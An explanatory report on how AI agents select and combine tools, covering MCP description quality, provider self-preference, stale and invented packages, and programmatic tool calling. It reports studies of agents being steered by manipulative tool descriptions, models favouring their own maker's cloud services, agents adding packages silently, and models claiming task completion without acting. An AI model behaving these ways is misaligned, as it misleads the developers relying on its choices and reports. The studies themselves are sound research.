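Much of the metadata that the model depends on is bad. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated scan of 856 tools from 103 servers. The scan found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, though that figure partly reflects a demanding checklist. It is harder to excuse the 56% that didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Other common faults were unstated limitations and unexplained parameters.

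Hasan and colleagues describe a tool for historical share prices. Its description required either a period or "start and end", but didn't name the two date parameters or give their format. An agent asked about a single month would therefore request several years of prices, which made its answers slower and more expensive. Naming the parameters and specifying a date format fixed the problem.

Longer descriptions are not always better. When Hasan and colleagues had a language model fill in everything missing from the descriptions, the median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps and performed worse in about one case in six. Shorter descriptions with only some of the additions often did as well as the full ones. Leaving out the usage examples caused no measurable loss.

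Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions*. In 3,449 cases, the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. This is worse than leaving the meaning out, because an agent may send a valid request that does the wrong thing. The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also use. This may matter less than the count suggests, because tool names rarely influenced the models that Li and colleagues tested.

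Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better description gets a server chosen more often. They assembled ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and corrected the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, then chose the corrected server 72% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 20% expected from an even split, not with how often the model chose the same server before the correction, so the true gain is uncertain.

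The advantage may also shrink as more competing tools adopt fuller descriptions. In the email task, Li and colleagues found that a fuller description helped in three of the models when most competing tools lacked one. The benefit disappeared when most of them had one, and Gemini even favoured the short version.

### Writing to win calls

Wang and colleagues made tool descriptions more accurate, but a tool's owner can also get agents to call it more often by making its description more flattering. Faghih and colleagues left the tools unchanged and added a sentence to one description saying that the tool was superior and should take priority. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as an identical one with the original description. Combining several such edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

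Newer models vary widely in how much sales language affects their choice of tool. In an exploratory test with five tools, *Advertising to Agents* found that DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the tool with the heaviest sales language in every trial, regardless of its position in the list. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Of the flaws Anand and Chattaraj planted, exaggeration remained the most effective on strong models. The six commercial models called a tool with inflated claims in 21.6% of the tasks where one was present. For example, when asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose an "advanced" converter over the ordinary one, though the task didn't need the extra features. Across all six kinds of flaw, the average share of calls that went to planted tools ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. More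 expensive models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.2 averaged 18%, compared with 3% for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tool descriptions may become exaggerated without the owners deciding to exaggerate. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents wrote the descriptions for the tools they were selling. Nobody steered them towards or away from exaggeration, but they distorted the market by tailoring their descriptions to the buyers' models. A company that lets an AI system write its tool descriptions and rewards it when the tools are used should expect something similar. A description can also contain hidden instructions that attack the agent, which is a security problem rather than a form of advertising.

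### Is an even split the right goal?

Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its real usefulness, but they measure it as distance from an even split. An agent that always chose the best of five APIs would therefore get the worst possible score for API bias. The measure matches the definition only if the tools are equally good. The researchers grouped APIs by comparing their metadata and checking the groups by hand, which can establish that two APIs offer the same function but not that they are equally fast, cheap or reliable.

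One argument for the measure is that a model that can't observe the tools' quality has little basis for a strong preference, so its favourites are unlikely to be the best tools except by luck. The model probably isn't relying on knowledge from its training data about which providers are dependable, because scrambling the names would then have changed its choices a great deal, and descriptions turned out to matter more. An even split also treats providers fairly when nobody knows which is best.

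Once someone knows which tool is best, choosing evenly among them sacrifices accuracy. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, tested three providers that answered yes-or-no questions through the same interface. Their accuracies were 64%, 52% and 12%, so picking among them at random would give about 43%. The differences can also depend on the question. With three web-search services, choosing the right one for each query would have cut costs by 37.5% and improved a standard score for answer quality by 11.8% compared with the best single service. Those gains are an upper limit because they assume perfect knowledge of which service will do best.

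Chu and colleagues take the decision away from the model. The agent calls one general tool, such as `web_search`, and software behind it picks the provider. The core of its scoring rule is

*V* = *u* / (1 + *τ*/*L*)

where *u* is the expected quality of the answer from 0 to 1, *τ* is the expected delay and *L* is the delay the company considers acceptable. If *L* is 1.5 seconds, a provider with quality 0.65 that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.325. One with quality 0.1 that answers instantly scores 0.1. A simpler rule that subtracts a penalty for delay can put the fast, useless provider on top.

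The software updates its estimates after each call and sometimes tries providers whose estimates are still uncertain. On the yes-or-no questions, it reached about 60% accuracy with roughly half the delay of always using the best provider. Advertising has no effect on it because it doesn't use the descriptions. But it needs a way to judge each answer, and it gains little when one provider is best at everything.

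The company's accountants will want a single source of exchange rates for the invoices in złoty, because identical invoices should not cost different amounts depending on which converter the agent called. The company therefore probably needs neither random choice nor a system that learns. The designer can run all three converters on a few dozen past invoices, much as *Toolflation* ran every tool before opening its market, and then show the agent only the one that did best.

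## When does it use outside software, and when does it write its own?

A designer who gives an agent a list of tools can remove the bad ones. An agent that writes a program usually has no such list. It uses services and packages it remembers from training, looks up others, or writes the function itself.

Suppose the furniture buyer has a small program that checks invoices and fetches the same złoty rate from a currency service hundreds of times a day. A developer tells an agent to "add caching" so that the program can reuse a recent rate.

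The agent could connect the program to a hosted service, most likely one that runs Redis, a popular store for short-lived data. Someone has to open an account, pay the bill and keep the access key safe. The agent could instead install a library, which is ready-made code that runs inside the company's program. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) points out that every library brings licence terms, another opening for attackers and upkeep that grows over time. The agent could also write a few dozen lines of code itself, which would need no account or outside package, but the company is responsible for any bugs in them.

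If the agent writes a small cache that keeps the rates in the program's own memory, and the company later runs two copies of the program, each copy will hold a rate fetched at a different time, and identical invoices could have different totals. With Redis, both copies would share one rate. The developer may not know that the agent made a choice, because agents can add a package without mentioning it in their reply, as Lulla and Zhang note.

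### Newer models write more themselves

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, compares five Claude models on identical prompts. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four new projects: a subscription web app, a Python API, a single-page web app and a command-line tool. The prompts covered 20 tool categories and never named a product. Each model answered every suitable prompt in three separate runs, which gave 810 answers per model. The researchers reset the project after each prompt.

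Custom code made up 11% of the picks for Sonnet 4.5 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The rise was uneven:

| Share of picks that were custom code | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
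| User login | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags (switches for new functions) | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Fable 5 chose Stripe in all 21 of its payment picks and never wrote its own replacement for a payment company. An agent can write a cache in minutes, but handling card payments requires a connection to the card networks, which it can't create just by writing code.

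In the caching answer that Amplifying prints, Fable wrote that memory was enough because the project had no Redis or database and ran as a single process. For one login system, it wrote that the hosted service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It instead built a simple login that a developer could later replace by changing one file. Fable named a product to switch to later in 53 of its 163 custom builds, and it named Redis for all 16 caches. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its choice, but the one about Supabase accounts is plausible, since an agent that has to finish the job can't wait for someone to sign up.

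Amplifying attributes the increase to the newer generation of models, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have training data up to the same month and had results within a point of each other. That is reasonable but not certain, because Amplifying tested the three older models in February and the two newer ones in June, and Claude Code itself may have changed in between. The newer runs also produced a clear pick more often, partly because the older models sometimes stopped to ask a question or request permission. This doesn't explain the increase, because custom code still rose from about 10% of all answers, including those without a clear pick, for the three older models together to 20% for Fable.

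The February edition of *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) uses the label "custom" loosely. It counts Python logins as custom when the agent assembled them from two security libraries instead of using a login service. Ong and Vikati also had Claude Code extract the picks from its own answers. When they checked 50 of the custom picks by hand, about 80% were features the agent had built from scratch.

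The larger limitation is that the projects were nearly empty. They had no users and often no database, so postponing Redis was sensible. An agent working for a company that already runs Redis might well use it. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, who have reason to worry if agents stop choosing their products. This interest may explain why the report calls a home-made cache "a deferred sale", but it isn't a reason to distrust the counts.

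Other agents write their own code too. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found custom code in 33% of Claude Code's picks and 28% of Codex's. Most of the categories differed from those behind the earlier rise from 11% to 21.4%, so these figures can't extend that series. Amplifying has since tested agents from OpenAI and Meta, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the original runs. Lulla and Zhang have come closest, with a controlled experiment that they have registered but not yet reported. They plan to give Claude Code and Codex the same five projects, with instructions to prefer libraries, to prefer custom code, or with neither instruction.

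If the trend is real, it also affects companies that keep buying software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) argues that when a customer could credibly build its own software, a vendor's price can fall before the vendor loses any sales. How credible that option is depends on how much work remains after the first version.

### Does a model favour its own maker's services?

When an agent does choose a product, the company that trained its model may own one of the options. OpenAI bought Statsig, a feature-flag service, and Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. Ong found that OpenAI's Codex chose Statsig in 27% of its answers about feature flags, while Anthropic's Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun in 63% of its answers about JavaScript software, compared with 13% for Codex.

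*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) later asked agents which language model API to build on. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never named their own makers when asked in English, but did so in about half of their answers in Chinese. Each agent ran in its maker's own harness, whose standing instructions may have affected the result. A difference between two agents' answers also can't show which agent is biased, or whether one simply rates the product more highly.

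*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark with a better basis for comparison. In each of its 20 scenarios, a Python program needs an outside service and several large providers sell a suitable one. For example, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all offer services that extract data from invoices. The researchers tested ten models tied to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one provider because of their partnership. As controls, they also tested three models with no known ties to any of these providers: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast.

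For each scenario *s*, the bias is the difference between two shares:

*δ*ₛ = *p*ₛ − *c*ₛ

Here *p*ₛ is the share of the model's code that uses its own provider, and *c*ₛ is the average share of the controls' code that uses that same provider. A program that uses two providers counts as half for each. The overall score is the average across scenarios, weighted by how many outputs the model produced in each:

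VIB = Σₛ *w*ₛ*δ*ₛ

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, used Google's services in 47.0% of its code when it answered in a single reply. The three controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. The difference of 18.8 percentage points is Gemini's bias toward Google's services.

Catal and colleagues measured this both in direct generation, where the model writes one piece of code in one reply, and in agentic work, where it builds a project of ten files. Seven of the ten models took both tests:

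| Model (provider) | Direct generation, points | Agentic work, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 |

In direct generation, six of the ten models clearly favoured their own provider, but two clearly used theirs less than the controls did. One of these, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, used Amazon 13.8 points less. In agentic work, all seven models favoured their own provider.

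The agentic projects were larger, which might have explained the increase. To check, the researchers had three models write the same ten files in a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43% of the core files when it wrote them in a single reply and 79% when it worked as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon in 23% and 70%, respectively. GPT-5.4 Mini's results changed little. Something about working in a loop therefore strengthens the bias in at least two models, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

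The controls remove the effect of general popularity. If Amazon's file storage is just the best known, the controls will choose it often too, and the subtraction cancels that out. But the controls are also biased, as Grok's low use of Google shows, so Catal and colleagues recalculated the scores with every combination of the three controls. The clear positive results all stayed positive, but the direct score for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from −10.0 to +4.8, so its small negative result is inconclusive.

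Controls cannot show why a model favours its provider. Google's models may have seen more of Google's documentation in training and so may write better code for Google's services, which would partly justify the preference. The benchmark also included no Anthropic models, and the Gemini models it tested date from 2025.

Telling a model about the alternatives did not reliably remove the bias. In agentic work, models used their own provider in 67% of the core files when the prompt listed it first and 30% when it was listed last, similar to their bias toward the first tool in a list. Leaving the provider off the list worked far better, cutting its share from 35% to 0.7%. A company that cares which cloud its programs use should therefore give the agent a list of only the providers it approves.

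### How one choice spreads through a project

Each agentic project in VIBench began with a file that used the scenario's main service. Four later files did separate jobs that any provider could handle, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content. In one project, the program had to write log entries, and Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all chose Amazon for that. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four of the other jobs, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other providers.

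Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google as the provider for the first file in 76% of its projects. In those projects, 90.3% of its provider choices in the four later files were also Google. When GPT-5.4 Mini chose OpenAI for the first file, 79.3% of its provider choices in the later files were also OpenAI.

Some of this is ordinary consistency. In matched projects where the controls had also started with Google, they stayed with it 45% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with it only slightly more often than the controls. When the researchers set the first file's provider themselves, three models used that provider in 78% of the later work if it was their own and 50% if it was a competitor's. An early choice therefore does carry over, and more strongly when it matches the model's existing preference.

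Using one provider for everything can be a good decision, and plenty of human engineers would choose it, because it means one contract, one bill and one set of access rules. The risk is lock-in, where a company can't leave a provider without rewriting much of its software. An invoice program that starts by reading scans with Google might end up keeping its payment records there too, without anyone at the company comparing the options. Catal and colleagues measured only what the code used, not how much work it would take to switch. That depends heavily on how the agent writes the code. Fable's custom builds often kept the replaceable part behind one small interface, which would make switching providers later much easier.

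### Old versions from memory

An agent that decides to use a package also has to choose a version. A program's manifest file lists its dependencies, the outside packages it needs to run. A package manager downloads them from a public registry. A model's training data stops at a certain date, so the latest version in that data may be several releases old.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents declare outdated package versions. They wrote 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems, and ran each three times. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning any package. The researchers called a version stale if the manifest entry ruled out the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the open-source harness OpenCode, did so in 54 of 139 (39%).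 In most of the remaining runs, the agents declared no outside package.

More than half of the stale versions came from GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code automatically. Its files refer to ready-made steps by version, and it has no install command to look up the current one. Both agents wrote the version from memory every time, for example `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

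Neither Opus nor DeepSeek declared a stale version in the main package systems for JavaScript and Python. There they mostly ran commands that fetch the latest release, or wrote a version range that allowed it. In Maven, a package system for Java, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and ended up with 6 stale versions, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and ended up with 19. Checking the registry would therefore prevent most stale versions.

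YUL, the tool that gives the paper its name, forces that lookup:

1. The agent tries to save a manifest or run an install command that specifies a version.
2. The harness passes the request to YUL before executing it.
3. YUL looks up each package in its registry.
4. If a version is stale or a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the request and returns an error message, with the latest version if there is one.
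5. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new request.

In a separate set of runs with YUL switched on, agents using Opus corrected 39 of 42 stale versions, and agents using DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54. DeepSeek failed both times because it treated the correction as untrustworthy. It had never seen the newer version numbers, and in 11 runs it treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In one run it concluded that version 7 did not exist. Opus never treated the corrections as possible injections, probably because Claude Code tells the model to treat messages from these checks as coming from the user, while OpenCode presented them as errors from the file-writing tool.

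### Is the newest version the safest?

Sharma and colleagues cite 2015 research that found systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. That is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too. The researchers didn't count how many of the outdated versions had known security flaws, so the 29% figure doesn't measure how much of the code was vulnerable.

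Sometimes an older version is the right one. One task required a project to work with Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language because newer releases no longer supported Java 7. A rule requiring the latest version would block that choice.

New releases also carry a risk, because attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a poisoned version, which may go unnoticed for hours or days. Some teams therefore set a cooldown, a delay of several days before they accept an update. Sharma and colleagues mention cooldowns only as a cause of longer exposure to old flaws, but YUL as designed would push an agent towards a release that came out an hour ago.

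The check is a good idea, but always requiring the latest version is too blunt a rule. A better rule would require the newest compatible release that has been out for a few days and has no known flaws, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier check by Bagmar and Saraf that comes closer to this. It rejects install commands for packages that are misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable, but accepts older versions with no known flaws. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks its designers tried.

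### Packages that don't exist

Models also invent package names. *YUL* gives the example of `numpyfast`, which sounds like a faster version of the Python package NumPy. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent can correct itself. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and put malicious code in the package.

Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Even for the leading models, at least 5.2% of the recommended packages didn't exist. Those models are now old, and they weren't agents that could check a registry. Current agents should do better, but they can still skip the check. When the YUL researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, it edited the manifest, and YUL blocked the change.

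YUL can't help once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the package then exists and has a latest version. To catch such a package, a company needs a list of approved packages or a check on each package's age and publisher.

### What agents do in existing projects

Agents look more conservative about adding outside software in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects by November 2025. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. Many of the most common additions were tools for testing and development. An established project already contains most of the packages it needs, so an agent fixing a bug there seldom has to choose between writing its own code and adding a package.

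The agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, which Twist and Zhang consider good practice. Specifying a version makes a program's behaviour more predictable, but a version number recalled from memory can be out of date.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) looked at the security of these choices in the same collection of pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, and humans did 1.64% of the time. A fixed version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases. Moving to it would have required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break a program, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the humans'. This fits the idea that agents remember old versions, although the humans may have been doing different work, such as dedicated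 security updates.

The two studies differ on how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, while the figures from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more package systems and more pull requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap, which makes the 1.3% figure less certain.

The pull requests also predate Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the models that wrote the most code of their own in Amplifying's tests. And they come from established public projects, whereas a company's invoice checker is likely to start as an empty folder. For the checker's first week, the tests on new projects are probably the better guide. Once the checker has a cloud provider and many packages in its manifest, the agent will have far fewer of these choices to make.

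## How does an agent combine tools in a program?

Besides writing software for a company to keep, an agent can write a short program for one job and then discard it. Suppose the furniture buyer's agent has to check 200 invoices at the end of the month, each against its order and delivery record, which takes 400 lookups. With ordinary tool calls, the model could request several lookups in each reply to reduce the number of rounds, but all 400 results would still enter the context window, and the model would have to compare the figures by reading them.

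In programmatic tool calling, the agent instead writes a program that calls the tools. For the invoices, it could be as short as this:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
    order = get_purchase_order(invoice["order_number"])
    delivery = get_delivery(invoice["order_number"])
    due = delivery["quantity"] * order["unit_price"]
    if due != invoice["amount"]:
        print(invoice["number"], invoice["amount"], due)
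```

The results of the 400 calls stay in the program's memory, and the model receives only what the program prints. If 199 invoices match, the program prints a single line for the chairs, showing €12,000 billed and €11,400 due. The model can then deal with the two missing chairs in the usual way, one call at a time.

### From CodeAct to commercial products

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, an early research version of this approach in which an agent takes every action by writing Python code. They argued that models see a lot of code in training but few examples of the special formats for tool calls. Code also has loops, conditions and variables, so one action can apply the same tools to a whole list.

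One study compared code with plain text and with JSON, the structured format of ordinary tool calls, on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Of the 17 models tested, 12 solved at least as many tasks with code as with either other format. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. Most of the open models of the time solved almost nothing in any format, so their results are weak evidence about which format is better.

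CodeAct let the model see the output of each piece of code before writing the next. Later commercial versions put more emphasis on keeping results away from the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, applied the idea to MCP in September 2025. Its software, described in Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, reads the tool definitions from MCP servers and turns them into functions in the programming language TypeScript. The model gets a description of these functions and a single tool, which runs code. *Code Mode* reports that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, this way, but it gives no measurements.

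The first version still put every function's description in the prompt. Carey's later post, also titled *Code Mode*, introduced a server that covers Cloudflare's entire API in about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) reports that by March 2026 code mode was the default in the company's portals, which give agents a single connection to many MCP servers. Anthropic released its own version in November 2025, and OpenAI added one with GPT-5.6, which writes its programs in JavaScript.

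### Who went over the travel budget?

Anthropic illustrates its version with the question of which engineering team members exceeded their travel budget last quarter. The agent has three tools, which list the members of a department, return one person's expenses for a quarter, and give the budget for a level of seniority. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense lines for items such as flights, hotels and meals. With ordinary tool calls, about 2,000 expense lines enter the context window, and the model has to add them up for each person.

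With programmatic tool calling, the work goes like this:

1. Claude writes a script, which starts running in a sandbox.
2. The script calls the first tool and pauses. The company's software fetches the team list and returns it to the script, not to Claude.
3. The script looks up the budget once for each level of seniority.
4. It fetches the expenses of all 20 people at the same time.
5. It adds up each person's expenses and compares the total with the limit.
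6. It prints the two or three people who went over, with what they spent and what they were allowed.

Claude sees only the output of step 6. The script makes more than 20 calls without going back to the model between them. This also saves time, because each trip to the model takes a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds.

The budget example is an illustration, but Anthropic has also measured the feature on complex research tasks, where average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. This reduction is far smaller than in the budget example, where 200 kilobytes of expenses shrink to 1 kilobyte, probably because research requires reading much of what a search returns. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic's *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese edition of its guide to the feature, gives newer figures from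 two web research benchmarks, on which programmatic calling improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three models that anyone can download in a simulated company with 42 tools on 12 servers. Rai fixed the analysis in advance and ran each model on 119 tasks, such as adding up figures from invoices. Only some of the programs got a description of what each tool returns, including field names.

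| Share of tasks completed | Ordinary calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, two of the three models did much worse with code than with ordinary calls. A model writing a program has to name the fields of a result before it has seen one. If the delivery tool returns `qty_received` and the script reads `quantity`, the script crashes, whereas a model making an ordinary call reads the result and uses the number. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand. MCP servers can also supply them, but those in Zhang's study of tool search did not.

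Writing code also cut token use by 70% to 90%. Part of that saving came from how the agents got their tools, because those that wrote code searched for them while the others received all 42 definitions. In a fairer comparison, Rai had a small model pick the same short list of tools for both groups, and the agents that wrote code still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens.

Rai's models were small enough to run on one machine, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. To pass, an agent had to make exactly the right changes to a database. All 11 models did better when they could write code, and their average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. The number of calls that the model itself requested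 fell from about 60 per task to 16. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with judgement, but the difference is modest. The gain was 10.6 points on tasks that required filtering by several conditions and 7.6 points on those that depended on an exact limit or threshold.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* and found that 11 did at least as well calling tools through code as making ordinary tool calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. They typed the symbol for a line break where their scripts needed an actual new line, so any script longer than one line failed to run. These failures pulled code's average score slightly below that of ordinary calls, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Patel and colleagues attribute the problem to older generations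 of models, but GPT-5.4 mini is newer than GPT-5 nano, which didn't have it.

The tools in this test only returned the arguments they received, so the test could not detect the problem Rai found, of scripts that misread a tool's results. Its most useful finding is that Claude Sonnet 5 always left some calls out when it had to request 100 in one reply, although it requested all of them when there were 70. A script made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 with or without a script. Code cost more than direct calls for lists of up to about 26 calls, because its instructions were longer.

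The gain is also smaller for agents that can already run commands. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool that runs code. Success rates hardly changed. Costs fell by 25% for Claude Code on computing tasks and by 20% for Codex on repairs to existing software, but showed no clear change for Claude Code on repairs or Codex on computing tasks. Claude Code wrote 40% more output on repairs, partly because it had to write a script for every edit.

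These results favour using a program for the month-end invoices, because the steps are the same each time, there are hundreds of lookups, and the company can describe what its own tools return.

### What the model no longer sees

The script that Anthropic publishes for the travel budget adds up every expense the tool returns, without checking that each one is for travel. If the tool also returns a €2,000 laptop, the script will report the employee who bought it for overspending on travel, and Claude will see only a name and a total that look reasonable. If Claude had read the individual expenses, it could have noticed the laptop.

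The invoice script at the start of this section has the same weakness. It compares the amount billed with the value of the goods delivered, so it would pass a second invoice for chairs that the company has already paid for. It would also pass an invoice with the right amount but a new bank account number, a common sign of fraud. A careful clerk would question both. A program applies only the checks that its author thought of, and the agent wrote this one before it had seen any of the invoices.

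A similar problem appeared in tests on real MCP servers. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that code usually produced work of similar quality to separate tool calls, with fewer tokens. In some tasks with three servers, code did worse because the program lacked a branch for a situation that came up. An agent that made one call at a time could recover by changing its plan. Separate calls also suited open-ended work better, such as deciding which search results were relevant. Current models may write more complete programs than the ones tested, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, but they can't plan for data they have no reason to expect.

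Even if a model has all 2,000 expense lines in its context window, it can still overlook the laptop or get the sums wrong. A better design is to have the program print more than its answer. The invoice script could list every supplier whose bank account has changed, every order with more than one invoice, and ten of the matching invoices chosen at random. The model would still read only a small part of the data.

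OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends programs for stages with predictable steps, and direct calls where each result needs judgement or the work requires approval. Following this advice, the agent would use a script to look up and compare the 200 invoices, then handle the exceptions and payments one direct call at a time.

### Where the program runs

An agent's program can contain mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker planted, so companies run it in a sandbox. Cloudflare uses an isolate, a small, separate JavaScript environment that starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. The program has no internet access and can reach outside the isolate only by calling functions that represent the connected MCP servers. The agent's own software handles each call and adds the access keys, so the program never holds them. Cloudflare creates a new isolate for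 each program and deletes it afterwards.

Anthropic uses a container, a heavier kind of sandbox that can last for several programs. According to its documentation, Anthropic saves the container after about five minutes of inactivity and can restore it for up to 30 days.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but not what it does with the tools it has. If those include a payment tool, a faulty loop can pay 200 wrong amounts even if the sandbox works perfectly. Anthropic requires developers to mark each tool that programs may call, so a company can allow lookup tools and leave out the payment tool.

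### How data passes from one step to the next

Within one program, data passes through variables. The order number goes from the first lookup to the second without the model copying it, so the model can't copy it wrongly. How data passes between programs depends on the sandbox. Cloudflare's isolates are disposable, so whatever the next program needs has to go back through the model or into an outside system. In a container, the first program can save a file for the second to read.

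The same applies to explicit handles, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) term for identifiers that link calls to one server, such as the payment batch number mentioned earlier. A program can store the handle in a variable and pass it from call to call, so the model doesn't have to. But if the program crashes before it prints the handle, the agent is left with a half-filled payment batch and no way to refer to it.

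For slow jobs, an optional extension lets a server return a handle for the job, which the client can use to check on progress. A request for a manager's approval can therefore wait overnight without keeping a program running.

### How much should one tool do?

A developer can split the same functions into many small tools or group them into a few large ones. For invoices, separate small tools might look up an order's price, quantity and delivery date. A larger tool could return everything about the order at once. At the extreme, a single `finance` tool would take an argument that specifies which operation to perform.

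*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of dividing the same underlying functions into tools. It has 81 tasks in nine areas, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and four sets of tools for each area. The finest set had 8 to 10 tools that each did one thing. The next had four, for checking status, taking action, changing settings and analysing data. The third had one tool for reading and one for making changes, and the last had a single tool for everything. To secure a house for the night, for example, an agent needed eight tool calls with the finest set and three with the set of four. Nine models attempted every task three times with each set, for a total of 8,748 runs.

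| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models performed best with four tools. With two tools, the models picked the right one more often but completed fewer tasks, since they still had to fill in the arguments correctly. With a single tool, the models often answered without calling it, and some claimed to have completed the task.

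Four is unlikely to be a general rule. The largest model tested had only 20.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, the servers were simulated, and the agents made ordinary tool calls instead of writing programs. Small tools are less of a burden in a program because extra calls don't require extra rounds with the model. Varda and Pai also argue that models can write code for full, complex APIs that they would struggle to use as separate tools. As far as these sources show, nobody has run the MCP-GRANITE comparison with programs.

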